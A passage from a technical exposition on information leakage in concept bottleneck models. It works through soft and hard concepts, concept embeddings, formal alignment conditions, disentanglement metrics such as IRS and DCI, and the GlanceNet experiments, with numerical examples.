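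If we add a third concept that every animal has, such as eyes, joint training can set the eyes score to 0.99 for class A and 0.98 for all other animals. The label predictor σ(1000 × (eyes − 0.985)) then outputs a class A probability of 0.993 for animals in class A and 0.007 for the rest, so it classifies every animal correctly. The eyes score carries the label because the label predictor was too simple to work it out from horns and stripes. A small neural network could compute whether an animal has exactly one of those two features from the true concepts, so there would be less reason for training to put the label in the eyes score.

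Havasi and colleagues describe a similar limitation in the encoder. Most encoders predict each concept separately, so they cannot represent that fur and scales exclude each other. For a blurred animal that must have one or the other, the encoder gives each a probability of 0.5. If the model draws a separate 0 or 1 for each, it gets "both" or "neither" half the time. A label predictor that receives the probabilities can learn that (0.5, 0.5) means "one of the two". The soft scores therefore carry information about how the concepts are related, which is lost when the hard values are drawn separately.

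To test this, they let the prediction of each concept depend on the concepts already predicted. The hard model then got all concepts right for 81.4% of the bird photographs, up from 68.0%. Its label accuracy rose from 79.5% to 81.7%, close to that of the best soft model.

Their comparison of hard and soft models on the birds is harder to interpret. The ordinary hard model got all concepts right for 68.0% of photographs, against 48.1% for the independent soft model. Leakage can't explain this 20-point difference, because both encoders minimise the same concept loss and neither is trained on the label. A more likely reason is that Havasi and colleagues trained the hard model for 150 passes through the data and the soft models for 60. On the hospital records, both kinds of model were trained for 20 passes and scored 38.7%. The bird models also differed in their label predictors, which were linear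 for soft models and two-layer networks for hard ones.

### Concept embeddings

When a concept is represented by a single number, any extra information must be in that number too. It must either distort the probability slightly, as in the four-value table, or come with the encoder's uncertainty. A concept embedding avoids this constraint because it uses several numbers per concept.

Take the smallest possible version of the concept embedding model, with two numbers per vector. Suppose that for the concept "fur" the network computes

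ĉ⁺ = (1, s) and ĉ⁻ = (−1, s),

where s is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. The label predictor receives the mixture

ĉ = p̂ (1, s) + (1 − p̂) (−1, s) = (2p̂ − 1, s).

The first number holds the probability of fur and the second holds the species. If the scoring function that computes p̂ uses only the first numbers, p̂ can be perfect whatever s is, and storing the species does not increase the concept loss. The leak is also much harder to remove with noise. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 almost erased C2 from the four-value score, but here the values for cats and dogs are 2 apart, so the same noise has practically no effect.

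Intervening on p̂ doesn't reveal the problem, because the label predictor gets the species from s rather than from fur. For a furry animal, the correct intervention sets p̂ to 1 and gives (1, s), while the incorrect one sets it to 0 and gives (−1, s). The predicted species is the same in both cases, so neither intervention would change the model's label accuracy.

This added leakage comes from letting the network compute new vectors, ĉ⁺ and ĉ⁻, for each photograph, which also lets the model do well when its concept set is incomplete. If the two vectors were the same for every photograph, the mixture would depend on the photograph only through p̂ and could carry no more information than p̂ does. An intervention would then remove everything except the chosen concept value.

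*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* argues that concept embeddings have higher entropy than ordinary concept scores, so they tend to amplify leakage and may be less interpretable as a result. Makonnen and colleagues also list them among the representations more likely to leak. The two-number example shows that a representation can leak without increasing the concept loss, but how much of this capacity for extra information a trained model uses has to be measured experimentally.

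Espinosa Zarlenga applies the same reasoning to side channels. He treats the extra path as a representation shared by all the concepts, which may carry both task leakage and inter-concept leakage. Havasi and colleagues add a side channel to prevent leakage, since it leaves the named concepts free of other information. They disagree about where to look for leakage, because the named scores may carry no other information even though the label predictor as a whole receives information from outside the concepts.

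### Can hard concepts leak?

Havasi and colleagues say that hard models avoid leakage because they pass only 0s and 1s to the label predictor. Makonnen and colleagues say that hard concepts also leak, though less, and cite Mahinpei and colleagues' random-concept experiment. That experiment can't resolve this disagreement, because hard values that match the annotations carry only the information in the true concepts.

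Part of the dispute comes from differing definitions of leakage. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) defines it as the information that soft concepts provide about the label beyond what the hard representation provides. If "hard representation" means the encoder's own thresholded output, a hard model has zero leakage by definition, because its concepts are that output. Makonnen and colleagues instead compare the encoder's output with the true concepts, so under their definition a hard concept can leak, but only through its errors.

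Return to the independent concepts C1 and C2, and suppose the encoder outputs only 0 or 1 for C1.

| C1 | C2 | Share of examples | Predicted value of C1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25% | always 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 25% | always 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 25% | 1 in 40% of cases, otherwise 0 |
| 0 | 0 | 25% | always 0 |

The encoder is wrong on 40% of the examples in one quarter of the data, so its overall accuracy is 90%. It outputs 1 for 70% of examples with C2 and for 50% of those without it. The prediction therefore carries 0.03 bits of information about C2, while the true C1 carries none. If the same number of errors were split equally between examples with and without C2, accuracy would still be 90%, but the prediction would carry no information about C2.

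Someone who also knows the true value of C1 learns more, because C2 must be present whenever the prediction is 1 and the truth is 0. If the label is C2, Makonnen and colleagues' definition of leakage, which conditions on the true concept, gives 0.12 bits instead of 0.03.

This leak is far smaller than in the soft case. The soft score revealed C2 completely while predicting C1 with perfect accuracy, whereas a perfectly accurate hard prediction is identical to the true concept and cannot leak. At 90% accuracy, no other arrangement of the errors would reveal more than 0.03 bits about C2. But small leaks can add up across concepts. If a model had a hundred independent concepts like C1, each misread in the same pattern, someone could determine C2 about 98% of the time by counting how many predictions were 1.

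Whether the model uses such a leak depends on how its label predictor was trained. Suppose again that the label is C2 and that C1 is the only concept. With sequential training, the label predictor can learn that C2 is more likely when the predicted value of C1 is 1, and it reaches 60% accuracy. With independent training, it learns only from true values of C1, which carry no information about C2, so it stays at 50%. The concept predictions, and therefore the amount of leakage, are the same in both cases.

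Independent training is also part of what protects the hard models that Havasi and colleagues built. These models draw 0s and 1s at random according to the encoder's probabilities instead of applying a threshold. They pass each draw to the label predictor and average the answers over 200 draws, so the result still depends on the exact probabilities. For example, with the four-value score, a change in C2 would shift the final answer by up to 0.01. The label predictor can't amplify this shift, because it was trained on true concepts, not the scores. The same is true of an independently trained soft model. In Havasi and colleagues' experiments, both kinds improved when people corrected their concepts, while sequential and joint soft models got worse.

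Errors in real data are likely to follow patterns. Havasi and colleagues point out that some bird photographs don't show the belly, although the annotations still list its colour. The encoder must then predict the colour from the rest of the bird. If it confuses two species, it will tend to give the belly colour of the wrong one, so its errors will carry information about what the bird looks like.

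## Does formal alignment rule leakage out?

Strict alignment rules out leakage. In *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, Marconato and colleagues prove that if each learned variable responds to only one human concept, the variables can't help predict a label that depends on anything else. The proof covers only exact alignment, and a nearly aligned representation can still leak a lot. They also argue the reverse, that zero leakage means a representation holds no outside information, but that argument contains an error.

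### Generative factors and name transfer

The theory starts from generative factors, G₁ to Gₙ, which are the properties of the world that determine an input. For a photograph of an animal, they might include its fur, its size, the background and the camera angle. People have names for only some of these factors. The encoder turns the photograph into learned variables, M₁ to Mₖ. Averaging these variables over all photographs with the same factor values gives a direct map from factors to learned variables, and alignment is a property of this map.

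The factors may be correlated through a common cause, as long as changing one doesn't change another. Suppose two photographers each took half of the pictures in a collection of animal photographs. The first took 80% of hers outdoors, and 80% of her animals were large. For the second, both figures were 20%. Within each photographer's work, size and background are unrelated. Across the whole collection, an outdoor photograph shows a large animal 68% of the time, compared with 50% for all photographs. But if someone edits an outdoor background into photographs chosen at random, the animals are still large only 50% of the time.

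Forcing a factor to a value is usually written with *do*, to distinguish it from observing that value. In *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms*, Suter, Miladinović and colleagues (2019) call a data-generating process disentangled when forcing one factor to a value leaves the distribution of the others unchanged, even if observing that value would change it.

Marconato and colleagues imagine a person who turns one knob at a time and watches a display for each learned variable. If turning the fur knob moves a single display, always in the same direction, the person can label that display "fur". They call this name transfer. It fails if the display also moves when the person turns the size knob, because "fur" is then the wrong name for what the variable represents.

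A person's concepts need not match the generative factors. A colour-blind observer can't distinguish some wavelengths that affect the image, and most people recognise a red apple without knowing the biology that made it ripen. The definition of alignment works equally well with human concepts in place of factors, so a representation can be aligned with one person's vocabulary but not another's.

### The two conditions

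For each learned variable Mⱼ that a person should be able to interpret, alignment requires a single named factor Gᵢ such that

Mⱼ = μⱼ(Gᵢ, Nⱼ),

where μⱼ is a function and Nⱼ is random noise that is independent of the factors and of the noise in other variables. Two conditions must hold:

- **D1:** While Gᵢ stays fixed, forcing the other factors to new values doesn't change the distribution of Mⱼ.
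- **D2:** As Gᵢ increases, the average value of Mⱼ either always rises or always falls.

Every named factor must have at least one variable, and several variables may share a factor, as when one stores temperature in Celsius and another in Fahrenheit. An earlier definition, in *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022), had no noise term. Adding one lets a fur score vary between photographs of equally furry animals, as long as the variation is unrelated to any other factor.

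D1 is equivalent to disentanglement, which Marconato and colleagues define using a measure from Suter and colleagues called EMPIDA:

EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) = average over g of [ max over g′ of d( p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g)), p(Mⱼ | do(Gᵢ = g, other factors = g′)) ) ].

The first distribution fixes only Gᵢ, while the second also forces every other factor to a chosen value. The measure d is the distance between them. EMPIDA takes the largest distance for each value of Gᵢ and averages these maxima. A representation is disentangled if every learned variable has some factor for which EMPIDA is zero.

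Marconato and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to D1. If Mⱼ depends only on Gᵢ, forcing the other factors doesn't change its distribution, so the two distributions are identical and EMPIDA is zero. Conversely, if EMPIDA is zero for Gᵢ, then with Gᵢ fixed, every setting of the other factors gives the same distribution as their average, so Mⱼ doesn't depend on them.

D2 excludes variables that depend on one factor in a confusing way. Suppose animals come in five sizes and a variable takes the values 0.4, 0.9, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 from smallest to largest. The variable depends only on size, so it satisfies D1, and its value identifies the size exactly. But a person who increases the size sees the variable jump up and down and can't predict its next value. D2 also excludes a variable that is always 0.5, which satisfies D1 because it doesn't depend on any factor.

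For a concept that is either present or absent, D2 requires only that the average score with the concept be higher or lower than the average score without it. Most concept bottleneck models use concepts of this kind, so for them D1 is by far the more demanding condition.

D1 excludes even some well-behaved scores. For example, the calibrated tail score from earlier isn't aligned under D1, because turning the camera-angle knob changes the score while the tail stays the same.

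If some camera angle hid the tail completely, exact alignment would be impossible. Photographs from that angle would look the same with and without a tail, so the scores would have the same distribution. By D1, the camera angle can't affect the distribution, so it would also be the same with and without a tail from every other angle. The average scores with and without a tail would then be equal, which violates D2.

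Marconato and colleagues don't require perfect alignment in practice. They argue that slight differences in meaning rarely disrupt communication, and that alignment may only need to hold for the concepts and values that appear in explanations. A model that sorts apples by ripeness might need an aligned representation of "red" but not of "blue".

### Linear DCI

One test of alignment adapts DCI, a set of three measures that Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed. The letters stand for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness. *GlanceNets* uses a linear version in four steps:

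1. Collect inputs with annotated factors and compute their learned variables.
2. Fit a linear regression that predicts each factor from all the learned variables.
3. For each learned variable, calculate how its weights, ignoring their signs, are divided among the factors.
4. Summarise the spread of these weights by their entropy, and average over the variables.

The usual disentanglement score is 1 minus the entropy of a variable's weights across factors, taken as a fraction of the maximum entropy. A variable that helps predict only one factor has zero entropy and gets the best score, 1. If a variable's weights are split 90% to 10% between two factors, the entropy is 0.47 bits out of a possible 1, so the score is 0.53.

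The regression is linear because a perfect straight-line relation with a single factor satisfies both D1 and D2. But a variable can satisfy both without a straight-line relation, as Marconato and colleagues acknowledge, because it can rise with its factor along a curve. For example, suppose size varies evenly between 0 and 1 and a variable equals size to the tenth power. The variable is perfectly aligned, but a straight line explains only 44% of the variation in size.

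*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* replaces DCI's linear regression with a non-linear model such as a random forest, which can fit curves. But such a model can also fit the scrambled code for the five animal sizes, so this version of DCI can't check D2.

### The interventional robustness score

Marconato and colleagues prefer to test the two conditions separately. For D1 they suggest the interventional robustness score (IRS), which *Robustly Disentangled Causal Mechanisms* derives from EMPIDA:

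IRS(Mⱼ) = max over i of [ 1 − EMPIDA(Gᵢ, Mⱼ) / (largest distance of Mⱼ from its mean) ].

A score of 1 means that once one factor is fixed, changes in the others don't affect the variable at all. Suter and colleagues estimate EMPIDA from annotated data by grouping inputs that share factor values, without editing any images. IRS and linear DCI can check only annotated factors, whereas D1 applies to all factors, including unnamed ones.

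The original IRS compares averages rather than whole distributions, so it can miss leakage. For example, the earlier four-value score for concept C1 ranged from 0.01 to 0.99 and shifted by 0.01 with an independent concept C2. With C1 fixed, changing C2 moves the score by 0.005 from its average. The score's largest distance from its overall mean of 0.5 is 0.49. IRS is therefore 1 − 0.005/0.49, or about 0.99, even though the concept score reveals C2 completely.

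Linear DCI can miss the same leak. If a second learned variable stores C2 exactly, the regression predicts C2 from that variable and gives the leaky score no weight. The leaky score then has weight only in predicting C1, so it appears to carry no other information.

The difference in averages can be zero even when the leak is total. Suppose a fur score is 0.90 for every furry cat, and 0.85 or 0.95 with equal probability for every furry dog. The average is 0.90 for both species, but any single score identifies the species. Marconato and colleagues avoid this problem by allowing d to be any measure of the difference between distributions. For the four-value score, fixing C1 as present gives 0.99 or 0.98 with equal probability. Forcing C2 to be present as well makes every score 0.99, which would be a large change under a measure that compares probabilities.

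They also list alternatives to IRS for testing D1, including the extended version of DCI that Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues introduced in *DCI-ES* (2023). *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) compared IRS with a range of disentanglement measures and found that most had weak or even negative correlations with it, including when the factors were independent. A model that ranks well on one measure may therefore rank badly on another.

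For D2, Marconato and colleagues suggest testing whether larger changes to one factor produce larger changes in the variable's average. They measure this with a rank correlation, which compares only the order of the changes. Even an aligned variable can do badly on this test. If the variable is the tenth power of size, raising size from 0 to 0.5 changes it by only 0.001, while the smaller increase from 0.9 to 1 changes it by 0.65.

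### A definition of leakage based on intervention

Marconato and colleagues define leakage using a label that the learned variables should be unable to predict. Their example uses dSprites, a dataset of simple white shapes on a black background. An encoder learns shape and size from full annotations, and then its training stops. The new task is to predict whether the shape is closer to the top right or the bottom left corner. Only position determines the answer, so if the shape and size variables can predict it better than chance, they must contain information about position.

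In *GlanceNets*, Marconato and colleagues attributed this kind of leakage to a shift between training and test data. During training, every shape sat in the centre of the image, so the encoder never learned to handle other positions. The later definition also covers cases with no shift, such as telling cats from dogs by fur and tail.

Let G stand for the factors that determine the label Y, and M for the learned variables, which should encode only other factors. The first step in the definition is to intervene on G by drawing its values at random, independently of everything else. This removes any correlation that a common cause produced between G and the named factors.

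The example of the two photographers shows why this step is needed. Suppose M records only the animal's size, and does so perfectly, and the label is whether the photograph was taken outdoors. M carries 0.10 bits about the label in the original collection, but 0 bits once the backgrounds are assigned at random. Task leakage, as defined earlier, subtracts out such correlations instead.

After the intervention, the leakage Λ is the gain in average log-likelihood from using M:

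Λ = max over q of E[log q(Y | M)] − max over r of E[log r(Y)].

Here q is a predictor that receives M, and r is one that ignores it. The best r always outputs the overall label frequencies, so its average log-likelihood is −H(Y). With logarithms to base 2, Λ is in bits. For the leaky fur and tail scores, q can identify every cat and dog while r does no better than chance, so Λ is 1 bit.

If the encoder is random, the definition averages q's predictions over all values of M that the encoder might output for the same input, then takes the logarithm.

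### The bounds on leakage

Marconato and colleagues prove that Λ lies between two amounts of mutual information, both measured after the intervention:

I(M; Y) ≤ Λ ≤ I(G; Y).

The lower bound holds because q can always output the true probability of each label given M. This gains exactly I(M; Y) compared with ignoring M. If the encoder is deterministic, q can do no better, so Λ equals I(M; Y).

If the encoder is random, the lower bound Λ can exceed the information that a single output carries about the label. Suppose there are two equally common labels, and the encoder outputs 1 with probability 0.9 for inputs with the first label and 0.1 for inputs with the second. If it otherwise outputs 0, a single output carries about 0.53 bits about the label. But Λ uses the average prediction over all possible outputs for an input. If q answers "first label" for 1 and "second label" for 0, this average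 gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 for every input, so Λ is 1 + log₂ 0.9, or about 0.85 bits.

The upper bound holds because the input can help predict the label only by revealing information about G. A predictor that knew G exactly would gain I(G; Y) bits of information about the label, and nothing computed from the input can provide more. In the random-encoder example, I(G; Y) is 1 bit.

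### Why aligned representations have no leakage

The proof that alignment implies Λ = 0 has four steps:

1. By D1, the distribution of M depends only on the named factors it encodes, and G isn't among them.
2. After the intervention, G is independent of those named factors.
3. M is therefore independent of G, and also of Y, because Y depends only on G.
4. The best prediction from M is then just the overall frequency of each label, so Λ is zero.

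In their appendix, Marconato and colleagues make the last step precise for random encoders. They use Jensen's inequality, by which the average of a logarithm is never larger than the logarithm of the average, to show that Λ can't be above zero. The lower bound I(M; Y) shows that it can't be below zero.

The proof doesn't use D2, so the scrambled code for the five animal sizes can't leak information about the background, even though it is hard for a person to read. D1 is also stronger than the theorem needs. Marconato and colleagues require only that M as a whole doesn't respond to G, a property they call content-style separation. For example, a variable that mixed shape and size would violate D1 but couldn't reveal position.

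Ruling out leakage between named concepts requires D1 in full. Suppose the concepts are fur, tail and retractable claws, and only claws distinguish cats from dogs. The claws variable should then predict the species. Marconato and colleagues treat claws as part of G and apply the theorem to the remaining variables, so aligned fur and tail variables have no leakage even when another variable in the same representation encodes the species perfectly.

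This result supports their reply to Havasi and colleagues, who blamed soft scores for leakage. A soft fur score that is 0.92 for every furry animal, whether cat or dog, satisfies D1 and can't leak. Hard scores can violate D1, as the earlier hard prediction of C1 did, because it was wrong only when C2 was present and so depended on both concepts. If C2 is the label, Λ for that prediction is at least 0.03 bits.

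The theorem gives no guarantee for a representation that is only nearly aligned. The four-value score had an IRS of 0.99, but if C2 is the label, Λ is 1 bit, the maximum possible. A high IRS is therefore not enough to apply the theorem, which requires exact alignment.

### Why zero leakage doesn't prove alignment

Marconato and colleagues also claim that if Λ is zero, M contains no information about G. In both the preprint and the published version, they justify this with the data-processing inequality, which they state as I(M; Y) ≥ I(M; G). If that inequality were correct, Λ = 0 would force I(M; Y), and therefore I(M; G), to be zero.

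The label Y is computed from G, so I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; G). M may therefore contain information about G that Y doesn't contain.

Two independent fair coin flips, A and B, are enough for a counterexample. Let G consist of both, let the label Y equal A, and let M store B. Knowing B doesn't help predict A, so Λ is 0, but M holds 1 bit of information about G. In the dSprites setting, A could be whether the shape is on the left or the right, and B whether it is at the top or the bottom. If the task is to tell left from right, a variable labelled "size" that actually records top or bottom has zero leakage by this definition. The variable is still not aligned, because moving the shape up or down changes its value.

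The error doesn't affect the theorem, because none of the proofs in the appendix use the reversed inequality. It does affect the suggestion that Λ can serve as a proxy for content-style separation. A positive Λ proves that M responds to G, but a Λ of zero shows only that M doesn't help predict the chosen label.

Testing more labels would close this gap when G has a limited number of possible values. For each value g, the label can be whether G equals g. If Λ is zero for all these labels, M is independent of G. In the coin example, the label "both A and B are heads" would reveal the leak. Half the time, M shows that B is tails, which rules out both being heads, so Λ is 0.31 bits instead of 0.

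## When does an aligned representation still leak?

Strict alignment rules out leakage as Marconato and colleagues define it, yet representations that seem aligned often leak. Some aren't aligned, and only seem so because they passed a weak test or were aligned only on their training data. Others are aligned and leak only under a different definition of leakage.

The theorem's measure, Λ, is interventional because it requires setting the factors behind a label to random values. Most other definitions are observational: they use the data as collected and subtract the information already in the true concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga defines task leakage and inter-concept leakage this way, as does *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025). Setting factors and subtracting correlations are different operations, so the two approaches can give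 different results for the same representation.

### Passing a test without being aligned

The earlier four-value score for concept C1 also changes with C2. It therefore isn't aligned, and it leaks 1 bit under both kinds of definition, but it does very well on linear DCI. As an illustration, give C2 a similar score with the roles reversed:

- score 1 = 0.01 + 0.97 × C1 + 0.01 × C2
- score 2 = 0.01 + 0.01 × C1 + 0.97 × C2

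Each score reveals both concepts completely. With the scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a linear regression recovers C1 by giving score 1 a weight of 1.01 and score 2 a weight of −0.01. The weights are swapped for C2. About 99% of each score's weight therefore goes to its own concept, and linear DCI is 0.92 out of 1.

Marconato and colleagues describe an even more lenient version of the test. It adds an L1 penalty to the regression, which shrinks all the weights and sets the smallest ones to zero. With a penalty strength of 0.01, which they used in *GlanceNets* for photographs of celebrities, the weights of −0.01 become zero. Linear DCI is then exactly 1, although each score still reveals the other concept.

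Without the penalty, the test can give the lower result to the wrong variable. In the earlier case where a second variable stores C2 exactly, score 1 gets a perfect result of 1 even though it leaks. The second variable gets only 0.92, because the regression also uses it to subtract the small contribution of C2 from score 1.

Concept accuracy is a weaker test than linear DCI. Parisini and colleagues trained two concept bottleneck models on images of simple three-dimensional objects, one with λ = 0.1 and one with λ = 0.01. Both models predicted concepts and labels with 100.0% accuracy. When the researchers replaced every predicted concept with its true value, the label accuracy of the λ = 0.1 model did not fall. The λ = 0.01 model's label accuracy was 67 percentage points below that of a label predictor trained on true concepts.

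In all these cases alignment fails, and the test misses it. Two other uses of the word "alignment" can add to the confusion:

- **Matching names to variables.** *Foundations of Interpretable Models* describes alignment as a way of choosing between several possible translations of a model's concepts into human ones. In one example, a model has swapped its variables for "zero" and "one", and alignment means giving them the right names. Correcting the names doesn't remove any extra information from the variables.
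- **"Alignment leakage".** Parisini and colleagues use this term for concept embedding models, which compute one vector for "present" and one for "absent". They call a vector aligned if it matches the concept's true state. A model trained with random interventions may put more label information into the matching vector than into the other one. They found this on the bird photographs and a synthetic table of numbers, but not on their three other datasets.

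Neither use requires a variable to ignore other factors, so the theorem doesn't apply to them.

### Aligned only on the training data

A representation can also be aligned on its training images but not on others. Marconato and colleagues accept alignment that covers only some values of the factors, but such alignment doesn't prevent leakage when other values appear.

For example, suppose a size score equals the true size plus (horizontal position − 0.5), where position runs from 0 at the left edge to 1 at the right. If every training image has its object at position 0.5, the score equals the size and looks perfectly aligned. But for an object of size 0.6, the score is 0.2 when the object is at position 0.1 and 1.0 when it is at 0.9. No test on the training images could detect this dependence on position, because position never changes in them.

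Marconato and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind in *GlanceNets*, using the simple white shapes of dSprites. They compared an ordinary concept bottleneck model with their own model, the GlanceNet. A GlanceNet also learns to reconstruct the image from its learned variables, and it checks whether a new image resembles the training data before predicting a label. To see what this check contributed, they tested a GlanceNet without it too. The experiment had three steps:

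1. They trained each encoder with full annotations of shape, size and rotation, all of which varied. The shape's position stayed within a small interval around the centre. Each encoder had five outputs, three for the type of shape and one each for size and rotation.
2. They froze the encoders and applied them to images in which position varied freely.
3. They trained a logistic regression to predict a label from the five outputs, using 80% of these images for training and the rest for testing. The label depended only on position.

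In the paper's main text, a shape is labelled positive if it lies within a fixed distance of one corner, while the appendix contrasts the bottom-left corner with the top-right. In both versions, the label does not depend on shape, size or rotation.

Marconato and colleagues measured leakage as 2 × |accuracy − 0.5|, which is 0% at chance and 100% for a perfect predictor. They also repeated the missing-digits experiment, training encoders only on 4s and 5s and then predicting whether other digits were odd or even.

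| Model | Leakage on dSprites | Leakage on digits |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 80% | about 28% |
| GlanceNet without the check | 98% | about 30% |
| GlanceNet | negligible | about 2% |

On dSprites, the bottleneck model's 80% leakage corresponds to an accuracy of 90%, and the 98% leakage of the GlanceNet without the check corresponds to 99%. If the two labels were equally common, the five outputs must have carried at least 0.53 bits about position in the bottleneck model and at least 0.92 bits in the GlanceNet.

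The figures for the full GlanceNet are low because it rejects unfamiliar images instead of classifying them. It rejects an image if it reconstructs the image badly, or if the image's learned variables lie too far from the typical values for every training class. Marconato and colleagues gave each rejected image a random label, which brings accuracy down to chance. The model rejected almost all the dSprites test images and about 85% of the digits. But its five outputs still separated the two dSprites labels, so the representation contained information about position.

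In other runs on dSprites, where position varied and had annotations, GlanceNets scored up to 15 percentage points higher on linear DCI than bottleneck models. But in the leakage test, the GlanceNet without the check leaked more than the bottleneck model, possibly because reconstruction rewards the encoder for recording small movements around the centre and concept training alone doesn't. Because the linear DCI scores come from different runs, they don't measure how well aligned the leaking encoders were on centred images.

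Marconato and colleagues concluded from the results on digits that "alignment and disentanglement alone are not sufficient" to prevent leakage. A year later, they proved that alignment does prevent it. The claims are compatible because the proof requires alignment on the images where leakage is measured. The encoders in the digit experiment were aligned at most on their training images, so they were not aligned by the strict definition.

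More annotations of shape and size wouldn't solve the problem, because centred images can't show how an encoder responds to movement. Even training on varied positions may not be enough. Marconato and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which disentangled representations broke down on unfamiliar combinations of factors.

### Labels coarser than the factor

An aligned representation can leak under the observational definition when the annotations are coarser than the factor they label. Many annotations record only whether a concept is present, even if the factor varies continuously.

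Suppose animals' sizes are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The annotated concept is "large", meaning a size above 0.5, and the label is "very large", meaning a size above 0.75. A score that always equals the size is perfectly aligned with size.

A quarter of the animals are very large, so the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The score determines the label, so it carries all 0.81 bits. The true concept determines the label only for animals that aren't large, since a large animal has a 50% chance of being very large. Knowing the concept therefore leaves an average of 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the concept carries only 0.31 bits. By the observational definition, the difference of 0.50 bits is task leakage.

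There is no leakage under the interventional definition, because Λ applies only to labels that depend on factors other than the ones a variable should encode, and this label depends only on size.

This can happen even when the score doesn't equal the size. Suppose a network has learned the concept "large" and outputs σ(20 × (size − 0.5)). It gives 0.982 for a size of 0.7 and 0.998 for a size of 0.8. A threshold of 0.5 always identifies "large" correctly, and a threshold of 0.993 does the same for "very large". Every size still has its own score, so the score carries 0.81 bits about the label.

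Whether we should call this score aligned depends on the human concept. If the concept is "size", the score is aligned. If the person's vocabulary contains only "large", we can split the size into two parts:

size = 0.5 × C + 0.5 × U,

where C is 1 for large animals and 0 for others, and U is the animal's position within its half of the range. U is evenly spread between 0 and 1 and independent of C. If we treat U as random noise, a score that equals the size satisfies both conditions for alignment with "large". But the label depends on U as well as C, and the theorem doesn't cover labels that depend on the noise. If we instead treat U as a factor, changing U moves the score while C stays fixed, so alignment fails.

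The choice affects what happens when a person sets a concept score by hand. Suppose the model has learned to predict "very large" whenever the score is above 0.75. A person sees an animal of size 0.6, confirms that it is large, and sets the score to 1. The model now wrongly predicts "very large". It would make this mistake for half of all large animals, even though the person gave the correct concept value each time. A person who could enter the actual size would avoid the problem.

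Parisini and colleagues name overly expressive scores as a cause of leakage when the annotations are binary. In their experiments, giving more weight to the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and more remained in models that used logits than in models that used probabilities. Their measure can't distinguish foreign information from finer detail about the concept's own factor, so the remaining leakage could include both.

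The minimality condition in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* has the same limitation. An aligned size score violates the condition because it also indicates how large a large animal is.

### Coarse labels and correlated factors

Correlation between concepts isn't enough to create leakage. Scores that copy binary concepts exactly have no observational leakage, as in the earlier example of fur and tail annotations. If the correlation comes from a common cause, they have no interventional leakage either, because setting one concept to random values doesn't change the score for the other.

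The result changes when the factors vary continuously but the annotations don't. In another worked example, the factors are an animal's size and the brightness of the background. Both follow a standard normal distribution, and their correlation is 0.8 because the location affects both. Each aligned score equals its factor. The annotations record only whether the animal is "large" and whether the background is "bright", meaning that the factor is above its median.

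| Pair | Information shared in the original data | After forcing brightness to random values |
|---|---|---|
| Size score and brightness score | 0.74 bits | 0 bits |
| Size score and "bright" annotation | 0.38 bits | 0 bits |
| "Large" and "bright" annotations | 0.27 bits | 0 bits |

The first figure comes from the formula −½ log₂(1 − ρ²) for two normal variables with correlation ρ. The third follows from the 79.5% agreement between the two annotations.

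The amount of inter-concept leakage depends on which observational comparison we make. Espinosa Zarlenga compares a score with the other true concept, which gives an excess of about 0.1 bits. Comparing the two scores with each other, as Moreau and colleagues and Parisini and colleagues do, gives 0.47 bits. (Parisini and colleagues first divide each amount of information by the variables' entropies, so their published score would have a different value.)

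Yet changing the brightness never changes the size score. Alignment holds, and the excess arises because the annotations discard information that the scores keep. The exact size and brightness also share 0.74 bits, so using them as the baseline would remove the excess.

The best guess about the background is "bright" whenever the animal is larger than the median. This guess is right 79.5% of the time, whether we know the exact size score or only the annotation. The exact score adds information about how reliable each guess is. The guess is little better than chance for an animal of nearly median size and almost certainly right for a very large one.

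Parisini and colleagues imagine a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't among the concepts, so the model may learn to encode spread in the grade score. The score would then predict spread better than the grade annotation does. But if higher-grade tumours spread more often and the annotations record only "high" or "low" grade, a score that measured only grade, but more finely, could also predict spread better than the annotation. An excess found in observational data would fit either explanation. Comparing tumours of exactly the same grade could distinguish them, by checking whether the score still differs between cancers that have spread and those that haven't.

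### Mixing within a block

The strict definition requires a separate variable for each factor, but some groups of variables make sense only together. For example, a model might store an object's position as a distance and an angle instead of horizontal and vertical coordinates. The distance and the angle each depend on both coordinates, so neither is aligned with either one.

Marconato and colleagues therefore define block-wise alignment. They divide the factors and the learned variables into blocks and adapt the two conditions:

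- **Separation between blocks:** each block of variables depends on only one block of factors, though variables may mix factors within a block.
- **A predictable and reversible relation:** a person can anticipate how the variables respond to a change in the factors, and the average values of the variables determine the factors.

The leaky pair of scores 1 and 2 can meet both conditions. If C1 means "on the right" and C2 means "near the top", and we treat position as one block, then the two scores together determine both concepts, and the relation between scores and concepts is simple. Each score still fully determines the other concept, so there is 1 bit of inter-concept leakage. This leakage is also interventional, since moving the object up or down changes the score for "on the right".

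Concepts can be more mixed than they are in these scores. Suppose the two concepts are independent and each is present half the time, and the model stores their sum, C1 + C2, and their difference, C1 − C2. Together, these variables determine both concepts, but the sum alone carries only 0.5 bits of information about each. Neither variable can accurately be named after either concept. A person would have to change both variables to move the object to the right without moving it up or down.

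In these examples, the block is aligned, although its individual variables are not. The theorem applies to the block as a whole, so variables that depend only on position can't reveal the object's shape. Block-wise alignment is enough when a person needs to trust the position as a whole, but not when each score has its own name and someone may intervene on it separately.

The missing-digits experiment raises a similar question. "Is a 4" and "is a 5" don't vary independently, because turning a 4 into a 5 changes both. We could treat the digit's identity as a single factor and all the digit concepts as one block. The definition would then allow an "is a 4" score to differ between 2s and 7s, because this mixes information within the block, but the score would still help tell odd digits from even ones.

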